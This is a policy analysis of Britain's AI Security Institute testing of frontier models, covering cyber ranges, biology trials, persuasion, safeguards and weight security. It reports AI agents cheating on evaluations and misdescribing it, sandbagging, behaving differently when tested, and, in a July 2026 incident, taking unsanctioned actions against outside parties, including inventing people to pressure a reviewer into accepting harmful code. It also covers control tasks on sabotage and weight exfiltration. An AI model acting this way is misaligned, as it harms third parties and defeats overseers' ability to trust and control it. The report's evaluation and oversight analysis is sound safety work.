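The testers then turn the threat into tasks they can score. The attack takes 32 steps across several machines, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that these steps fall into nine milestones. If testers recorded only complete successes, a model that failed at the second step would score the same as one that failed at the thirty-first.

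The next step is elicitation, in which AISI gives the model ordinary hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes). As a trusted partner, AISI can also switch off the developers' filters. In an experiment described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one model. Its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the unimproved set-up needed.

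Testers also need to know how well people do on the same tasks, because a model's score means little on its own. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that staff timed experts on over a third of its shorter cyber tasks. For the rest, AISI relies on experts' estimates.

A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so the testers repeat each task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

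The last step is to interpret the results. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. It did not extend this conclusion to well-defended networks, because The Last Ones has no defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

### What ten attempts can show

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That looks like a doubling within weeks, but ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate closely. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well:

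(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In this formula *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten attempts give 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%, and six give about 31% to 83%. These ranges overlap between about 31% and 60%, so both versions could have the same true success rate.

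Two results can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little, so it helps to compare them directly. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version, at up to 100 million tokens an attempt, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

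Other evidence suggests that the improvement is likely real. The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one Anthropic gave its partners. Some people who thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early version.

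An attacker may not need a high success rate, because he can try again. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). Even at 11%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is 44%. But a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder, which is another reason to include defenders in the test.

All ten attempts also used the same network, so the interval covers chance variation between attempts but not how the model would do against a different network. AISI's larger task sets have a similar limit. AISI calculates the standard error of an average score by dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. In a hypothetical set of 25 tasks with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4/√25 = 0.08, so the average is uncertain by about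 16 percentage points (two standard errors) either way. Adding 75 tasks would halve that uncertainty, while running each task 100 times instead of ten would barely reduce it, because most of the spread comes from differences between tasks.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI models now answer biology questions better than most people who might misuse that knowledge could. On AISI's open-ended biology questions, experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, which implies a score of about 61%. It matters more to a government whether a person without training can use this knowledge.

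AISI tested part of this by asking non-experts to write laboratory instructions for an experiment with a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the difference. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI, which is still a large effect.

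Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices at the laboratory bench. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

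The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed them, a difference that was not significant (*P* = 0.759). In cell culture, the easiest of the three, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier in cell culture and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

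This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the top of the range was 2.35. If AI multiplied the internet group's 6.6% success rate by that much, about 16% of novices would succeed, a rise that would matter to a government.

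The trial shows that high scores on written tests can overstate how much a model helps a beginner. A novice may not notice a wrong answer that an expert can spot and follow up with a better question. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA sequence analysis task, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the other group. Some of the skill is also manual and visual, and a video may teach it better than text.

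AISI's own laboratory studies, which it has described only briefly, seem more worrying. It reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, and that heavier users of the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. The link AISI saw could also arise if keen participants both ask the model more questions and work more carefully.

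A trial large enough to give a clearer answer would be expensive. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, roughly four times as many as took part. Trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A government therefore has to combine quick written tests, which may overstate the danger, with occasional trials of older models.

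AISI has also begun to test specialised biological AI tools. In October 2026 it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to the originals is less effective.

### Loss of human control

Testers studying loss of control need to know whether an AI system could escape oversight and whether it would try. To identify the abilities a system would need to escape, AISI borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. In fault tree analysis, for example, engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that would have to happen first. AISI then tests models on simplified versions of each ability.

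Its best-known results concern self-replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers. The benchmark has 20 tasks, and AISI has published a trend for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages and struggled with the later ones.

To copy itself in real conditions, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be about 13% (0.6⁴), before counting the risk of detection. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen none try to copy itself unprompted. The tests are more useful as an early warning, because a government that sees a steep rise in the separate abilities can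 prepare before any model can combine them.

Finding out what a system would do without being asked is harder. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability) and found none in the models' written reasoning. If the monitor could catch every case and the records were a fair sample, zero cases in 2,700 would put the true rate below about one in 900 with 95% confidence. But a model may not write down its reasons, and AISI accepts that its monitor could have missed some cases.

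In the summer 2026 incidents, agents acted against outside organisations although nobody had told them to. A programme that had measured only what models can do when instructed would have had little warning of this, which is a reason to test behaviour as well as ability.

### Influence on people

A government may also want to know whether AI could sway voters or customers better than the people who do so for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at AISI.

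In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

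The researchers then let 43 of the debaters train against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the trained debaters. Its advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it can fit into a conversation. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing when a partner was making things up.

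In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fundraising effect was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a typical conversation in the opinion experiments held their attention for 14 minutes, which is longer than most political messages do. Those experiments measured agreement on a scale rather than votes. The study shows that AI can persuade very well when people are willing to listen, but it cannot show how often people will be willing.

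AISI's evidence from ordinary use is less worrying. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. In an experiment, people who researched political issues with AI learned about as much as those who searched the web, and did not end up with more false beliefs. Chatbots that answer questions differ from those instructed to persuade, and a government would need to track both.

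### Crime and everyday use

AISI works with the Home Office and the police to describe how criminals might use AI. It tests a model by sending it a large set of requests for help with crime, reworded in many ways. Another AI system then marks each reply as a refusal, an empty answer or substantial help. The method is cheap and easy to repeat. But a model's explanation of embezzlement may add nothing to what a web search would find, and a single text exchange is unlike planning a real fraud.

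In early 2026 AISI published a method for measuring how models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which is closer to what a government needs to know. It had also planned to compare people who use AI with people who use only web search. Without such a comparison, the share of requests a model refuses measures its safeguards but not how much extra crime the police should expect.

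AISI found developers' safeguards much easier to get round for most crimes than for biological weapons, which developers guard against most heavily. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In AISI's analysis of attacks from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted them (R² = 0.097).

Research on the last domain, wide use, is the least like testing a model. AISI asked 2,028 people in Britain whether they used AI for companionship, emotional support or social contact. In the previous year 33% had, and 4% did so every day. The sampling error on the first figure is about two percentage points, not counting any bias in who answered. During one outage of a companion chatbot service, people posted in its online forum at more than 30 times the usual rate, and many posts described anxiety or lost sleep. People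 who post during an outage are probably the most attached users, so this shows that dependence exists but not how common it is.

AISI also examined more than 1,000 public software connectors that let AI agents use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new connectors let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. In 2026 AISI extended this monitoring to 177,000 agent tools. A list of published tools does not show how many people use them, but a financial regulator could ask banks directly. Research on financial risks depends more on that kind of information than on early access to models. The case for putting this research in a small frontier AI institute is weaker than for cyber attack or biology, since a university could run the surveys just as well.

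### What the tests miss

AISI's shorter cyber tasks have become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under that limit, and did the same with the sixth after AISI removed it. A test that a model always passes can show that the model has reached a certain level, but not how far it exceeds that level.

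The low token limit in AISI's tests affects the most quoted figure in the field, how fast AI cyber ability is growing. AISI measures this growth by the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months, which raises the growth in task length over a year from 2.8 times to 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one. AISI knows that the token limit understates what the models can do, but keeps it because success rates without it are too high to calculate a trend.

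Models may also detect that they are being tested. AISI saw a few cases in which a model did this and changed its behaviour. A model that behaves well only under observation would produce misleading test results. AISI has methods for detecting deliberate underperformance, but they worked less well on a larger model with a more complex task.

Cheating distorts results in the other direction. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating in AISI's cyber tests, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). The true rates may be higher, because AISI's monitor may miss some attempts. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time when staff asked them about it afterwards.

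AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a score, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated their results. Testers may not have time to read the records if a developer wants to release a model in a few weeks. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

The widest gap is between a model's performance on a controlled task and the real harm it could cause. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre acknowledged that testing in artificial environments gives only a "limited understanding" of real ones. Companies have alarms and staff who respond to them, so AISI's plan to add active defenders to its cyber ranges should help. Laboratory work also requires a novice to do more than follow instructions.

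Missing defenders and undetected cheating make a model look more dangerous than it is, while too little elicitation, token limits and deliberate underperformance make it look less dangerous. A government therefore cannot correct for these errors by adding a safety margin. The tested version may also differ from the one people use, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview. Results are most persuasive when several methods with different weaknesses agree, as they do on the rapid growth of cyber ability. On biology, the written tests and the laboratory trial still support different conclusions.

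### What only a state can add

Much of this work can be done outside government. Hong and colleagues work mainly at Active Site, a private research organisation, and they obtained models without safety filters. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design. METR estimates that software ability doubles about every four months, which is close to AISI's figure for cyber tasks. A state programme that only repeated such studies would add a useful check, but perhaps not enough to justify its cost.

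A state can bring secret knowledge of threats to this research. The NCSC and its intelligence partners know which methods hostile groups use and where they get stuck, while outside researchers have to guess at the obstacles. This knowledge matters because AI increases the danger much more by removing one of those obstacles than by speeding up something attackers already do easily. The American government's classified cyber tests rely on the same advantage.

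In chemistry and biology, the state employs people, such as those at the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, who may lawfully handle dangerous materials and know which steps are hard. AISI had some of the AI-written instructions tested in a laboratory to check its scoring. A private company could run such tests with harmless organisms but would find it harder with dangerous ones.

A public institute can also compare models from different companies by giving them the same tasks and the same number of tokens. This let AISI measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Each developer knows its own unreleased models but not its competitors', while AISI had tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025. Private researchers can make the same comparisons once the models are public.

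The Trends Report withheld the names of models and companies, so a hospital could not use it to choose the better-defended product. AISI's 2026 cyber reports name them, which makes the comparison far more useful to buyers.

A government could also check its tests against real events, since the NCSC learns of attacks on British organisations and the police record frauds. If models that score well on The Last Ones are later used in more successful attacks, the test measures something important. Otherwise, AISI should change it. AISI has said it will track how AI-driven searches for weaknesses perform on real systems, which would be a first step.

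## From findings to protection: remedies, infrastructure and staff

With a better test, a government can judge more precisely how dangerous a model is, but the test protects nobody until someone acts on the result. Developers have to repair the model and keep thieves from copying it. Hospitals, banks and laboratories have to prepare for the attacks the model makes easier, and someone has to investigate when an AI agent causes damage. AISI does some of this work, and British ministers have set up or promised several other bodies to do the rest.

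### Research on remedies

In its research agenda, AISI describes three teams that work on solutions. The safeguards team studies how to stop people from misusing a model. The control team assumes that the model itself may misbehave and tries to limit the damage, for example by having another AI system watch it. The alignment team looks for ways to build a model that would not attempt harm. AISI expects oversight and control to become less reliable as models grow more capable, so long-term safety depends heavily on alignment, for which nobody yet has a dependable method.

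For AgentHarm, a benchmark that AISI's safeguards team published in 2025, researchers asked AI agents to carry out harmful tasks. Leading models were surprisingly willing to comply without any jailbreak, and simple, reusable jailbreaks also worked on agents. The jailbroken agents remained competent. AISI kept some of the tasks secret and now uses them to test models' safeguards before the models are released.

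For control, AISI has sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The case covers an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secret information. The argument holds only if the testers who attacked the controls got the model to perform as well as it can, the controls work as well in daily use as they did in the test, and the developer allows a margin for error when it predicts the agent's behaviour from the results. Where evidence for any of these is missing, researchers can see what to study next. AISI also released ControlArena, a set of imitation company systems in which an agent has an ordinary job and a secret one, such as copying the company's model or sabotaging its safety research.

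Alignment research is more theoretical. AISI began with honesty, because a dishonest system could hide its other faults. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a judge, so that each exposes the other's errors. A known flaw is that a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. If each line doubled the work of refuting it, a 50-line argument would take about a million billion steps (2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵). AISI is optimistic about a fix but accepts that the fix may work only under strict assumptions.

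AISI cannot staff all of this work, so it also pays outsiders. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects. According to DSIT, the fund gives priority to ideas that would not otherwise go ahead. The larger Alignment Project had £27 million by February 2026 and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, with a second round due that summer. The average grant can't exceed £450,000, and will be lower if AISI kept money back for the second round. Researchers also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

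OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. DSIT lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business among the other backers, along with public bodies in Canada and Australia. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, argued that the hardest problems need independent teams "testing different assumptions and approaches", which is a good reason for a company to fund work it does not direct.

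Most of these projects are too new to judge, and the government has not said how it will judge them. A good test would be whether a frontier developer has adopted a method from the project, and whether AISI's red team then found that developer's models harder to break. This would be more useful than counting published papers, which would measure only the researchers' output.

### Keeping models from thieves

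A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief could train the model to stop refusing requests and use it unmonitored, and the developer could not withdraw the stolen copy. Theft would also defeat the American scheme of giving dangerous models to trusted partners first.

On 29 January 2026, the British government asked industry and universities how to prevent the theft of model weights. Its *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint research programme by DSIT, AISI and the NCSC. The programme also addresses attackers who steal the data a model processes or tamper with the system, and AI agents that compromise the computers they run on. A model might therefore steal weights itself, and AISI has built a test of whether one can smuggle them out while doing a legitimate job, without an AI judge noticing.

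The call lists eight possible research areas. One is attestation, in which a computer proves that it is running exactly the approved software and weights. Another is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while the processor is using it. The programme may also study how to detect intruders moving through the fast connections between AI chips, and how to stop people from reconstructing a model by asking it many questions.

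Monitoring could help protect a model's weights if the operator also limits outgoing traffic, because copying them would then take long enough for defenders to notice. If the weights fill one terabyte (eight trillion bits) and the limit is ten million bits per second, a thief would need 800,000 seconds, or just over nine days, to copy them over that connection. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so operators need several kinds of protection.

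Developers already have a strong reason to protect their weights, but they bear only part of the cost of a theft. If a theft would cost the developer £1 billion and everyone else £4 billion, a security measure that cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point would save the developer an average of £10 million a year and the country as a whole £50 million. If the measure cost £30 million a year, the country would benefit from it, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. A government could require the developer to adopt the measure, or it could fund research to make the measure cheaper. The British call is a step towards cheaper protection and includes a question about who would buy it.

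The call is also industrial policy, since it aims to make Britain "a trusted location for frontier AI development and deployment". A data centre that could prove nobody had copied a customer's model could sell that assurance. But the benefit depends on whether foreign developers choose to run their models in Britain.

The government added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in 2024. Asked whether large AI sites were of strategic national importance, the minister, Narayan, replied that data centres were "vital to the UK's prosperity and security", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres* (2026). But much of the concern with such infrastructure is keeping it running, and stealing a copy of a model doesn't interrupt a data centre's operation.

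Britain also has a Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which Pat McFadden, a Cabinet Office minister, announced in November 2024. TechRadar's *UK invites allies to combat the ‘new AI arms race’* puts its initial public funding at £8.22 million and says the laboratory would seek more from industry. *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* (Markson, 2024) reports that its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the NCSC, AISI and two universities. LASR studies risks "to and from AI", according to The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*, and aims to commercialise its results.

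*UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a news report on the launch, said that AISI seemed to do much of the same work. The two bodies could sensibly divide this work, with AISI concentrating on what frontier models can do and LASR on protecting AI systems from attack. Their joint programme on model weights spans both areas, so someone needs to decide which body leads it.

### Preparing for attacks and outbreaks

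Even perfect security at the big developers would not stop people from misusing open-weight models. Society therefore has to be able to withstand misuse, which is the purpose of three new bodies in the autumn 2026 Budget.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. Its first two tasks will be to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to an official description reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will contribute research and models. The newspaper Eastern Eye reports that the wider biosecurity initiative also includes £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures against priority pathogens.

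Both initial tasks deal with a threat that already exists. The lab's mission also includes prevention, but neither task involves making dangerous materials harder to obtain, for example by checking customers who order DNA. Detection helps only if someone responds, and here the lab can build on earlier work. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes a pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion, new ways of finding genetic traces of disease in wastewater, and a Biothreats Radar that gives officials real-time data on biological incidents.

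The National Cyber Shield is more ambitious. Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, made the case for it in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws that experts had missed for two decades. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* quotes him as saying that Britain could not protect its most important systems by "purchasing off-the-shelf vendor solutions". The NCSC believes that attackers with AI can already cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

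The NCSC plans to introduce the Shield in stages, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. AI systems will first look for weaknesses, then start to repair them. Later, agents in different organisations are supposed to identify and trust one another, share warnings and contain attacks, under the authority of each system's owner. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a five-year programme in which the NCSC provides the platform and data while industry builds the tools.

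An agent that can repair a hospital's network can also break it. Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive told ITPro that the plan would be a step forward if the government had a considered strategy, but not if it meant "ungoverned AI without clear oversight". The repair stage therefore needs a quick way to undo an agent's changes and an owner who understands what the agent may do. The summer's incidents are a good reason to keep human approval for changes to critical systems.

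The third new body is the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV). According to techUK, the NCSC has already used frontier AI to find hundreds of potential flaws in government code in a pilot called Project DROMOS. Repairing flaws is harder than finding them. If NERV found 500 serious flaws a week and their owners repaired 300, the backlog would reach 2,000 in ten weeks. The list of flaws would also be valuable to any spy who stole it.

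Better organisation can speed up repairs. An existing government service that monitors public bodies for known weaknesses has cut fix times by 84%, according to Computing's *Government launches new cyber monitoring service as fix times cut by 84%*. That would reduce a 50-day wait to eight days. In the longer run, techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) argues for technology that rules out whole classes of flaw, because people can't patch flaws by hand as fast as machines can search for them.

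The NCSC's figures give reason to question how much of this money should go to AI. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 of those as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). Computer Weekly put the previous year's number of nationally significant incidents at over 200. Either serious attacks became rarer or the NCSC changed how it counts them, but the figures do not show a surge. Most of the successful attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC saw no use of AI that created a new class of attack.

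In November the government announced £2.4 million to give small firms 75% off a basic security certificate. That is less than 2% of the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and NERV, and it pays for protections that would have stopped many of the year's attacks. The case for the larger sum rests on future threats, and the NCSC expects criminals or hostile states to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents but blamed old vulnerabilities that AI now helps attackers find.

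### When the state's own test goes wrong

A government that asks companies to handle dangerous models carefully has to do the same, and in July 2026 AISI failed to. It was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

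In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a human reviewer into accepting it. The reviewer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs were not independent, so the apparently large difference may be misleading. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused, so a single bad run may have led to others.

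AISI had itself given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox, the closed environment that separates them from AISI's other systems. AISI did not reconsider that decision fast enough as models improved. Some of the instructions also contained mistakes that led agents to think they could not solve the task within the rules. These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

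AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alarm on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and nobody noticed it for up to three days. The alarm came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI has since promised live monitoring that can block an agent, tighter controls on internet access and checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

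Those changes address the main causes, and AISI can take some further precautions. If agents need the internet only to download tools, AISI can keep copies of the tools on its own servers. Before each new run, staff should search for and remove anything an agent has left online. If a test does need the live internet, someone outside the team that wants the result should approve it, and someone on duty should be able to stop it. These controls will make some tests less realistic, so AISI may underestimate what a model can do. It should accept this because the people an agent might attack did not agree to take part.

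### Who hears about an incident, and who investigates

AISI informed GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, before publishing anything. The two organisations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and published a technical report, which Pinsent Masons says runs to 35 pages. It makes sense to tell the people who can still prevent harm before publishing.

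However, AISI chose that order itself, and a national rule could set it in advance. Within hours, a developer or testing body would warn anyone its agent had targeted, along with the NCSC and the company that made the model. Other testers who use the same model would hear within a day or two, because they may face the same risk. The public account could take a few weeks, which leaves time to repair flaws before attackers read about them.

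The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to such a rule. As introduced in November 2025, it would require providers of essential services and some of their suppliers to report a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and send a full account within 72. It does not cover AI developers as such, so if an AI agent attacked a water company, the water company could have to report the incident while the agent's developer would not.

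The investigator also needs to be independent of the people who ran the test. AISI has asked METR for an outside review, but the two were still settling its scope when AISI disclosed the incident, so the organisation under review would help decide what the reviewers examine. The planned National Agentic Security Unit could investigate instead if it had the right to demand records from companies and from AISI. Independence matters for the developers' incidents too. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of using their disclosures that summer to show off their products, and a company cannot clear itself of that suspicion.

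### Specialists, computers and clearances

AISI could find and explain its July incident because it employs people who understand AI agents. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI's practice of bringing technical experts into government as a blueprint for other countries, many of which rely on AI companies' own accounts. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

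Experts of this kind are expensive. In 2025 AISI advertised senior research posts at up to £145,000 a year, more than half of which was a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. A frontier developer can offer several times as much, so AISI has to attract people who want to do public work. With pensions and overheads, a specialist might cost £200,000 a year. AISI's £66 million would then pay for 200 specialists and leave £26 million for computers, laboratory trials and equipment. Employing 40 people at $250,000 each would use the American centre's entire $10 million.

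Computing costs rise as tests get longer. Suppose a centre put 40 models a year through 122 runs each, with 100 million tokens per run at an assumed price of $5 per million. It would spend about $2.4 million a year, nearly a quarter of the American budget. Developers can waive their charges, but that makes the testers more dependent on them. Public supercomputers reduce that dependence. Britain's AI Research Resource has two, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, and in February 2026 the government began asking suppliers about adding cloud computing, according to DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2026).

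Scientists who work on classified threats also need security clearance. If vetting took nine months and a researcher stayed for three years, that person would be unable to do secret work for a quarter of their time there. Many of the best candidates are foreign nationals, who may find it hard to get clearance at all. A testing body can reduce the problem by keeping most of its research unclassified, so that new staff can start at once.

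Unpredictable funding is less useful, because laboratory trials take most of a year and specialists will not leave secure jobs for a body that may not last. AISI's funding is settled for several years. According to ABC News, the American centre had lost staff by November 2026 and still had no permanent director, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

Britain has its own staffing problem. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees a strategy of building new AI institutions outside existing departments. Such bodies can move faster and may pay better. But AISI, the biosecurity lab, LASR, NERV and the Agentic Security Unit will all try to hire from the same few hundred people, and could bid against one another with public money.

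### What the state should pay for

A government has limited money and few specialists, so it should fund work that companies lack the incentive, authority or information to do. Companies lack the incentive to do work that mostly benefits others, such as developing safeguards for open-weight models or cheap security for small firms. They lack the authority to scan a country's networks for weaknesses or investigate a competitor's accident. They also lack information about competitors' unreleased models and the methods hostile states use.

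Under this rule, the state should not pay to make chatbots more accurate, because customers already reward companies for that. Alignment is a harder case, since developers need reliable products and already spend their own money on it. The state can contribute most by funding long-term theory and methods that might delay a release. The Challenge Fund applies the same rule to individual grants by preferring work that would not otherwise happen, although applicants have an incentive to claim that they need the money.

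Government can sometimes make up for a missing incentive without spending public money. For example, if a developer spends too little on protecting its weights, a law could require it to pay for that protection itself. Research should come first where nobody yet knows what to require, as with much of the security described in the January call.

The table rates the functions in this section. "Fully" means a funded body already does the work, whether or not it succeeds. "Partly" means the work covers only some of the need or is still being planned. Several American ratings are based on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for federal research on controlling AI systems, security standards for data centres, screening of DNA orders and plans for AI incidents. The plan is not evidence that this work was done, but classified work may go further than the public record shows.

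| Function | UK | Source | US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models and contain the tests | Partly | AISI, on the July runs | Partly | NIST, whose listed duties omit loss of control |
| Develop safeguards, control and alignment | Fully | DSIT, on the 60 projects | Partly | AI Action Plan |
| Protect model weights | Partly | UK government, on a programme at an early stage | Partly | AI Action Plan |
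| Prepare for biological threats from AI | Partly | The St Kitts Nevis Observer, on the planned lab | Partly | AI Action Plan |
| Find and repair weaknesses in networks | Partly | techUK, on the Cyber Shield | Partly | White House, on the June 2026 order |
| Require AI developers to report incidents under national law | Not at all | Hughes, on a transparency law that ministers have only threatened | Not at all | Hindustan Times, on a duty still under study |
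| Investigate AI incidents | Partly | Professional Security, on the planned Agentic Security Unit | Partly | AI Action Plan |
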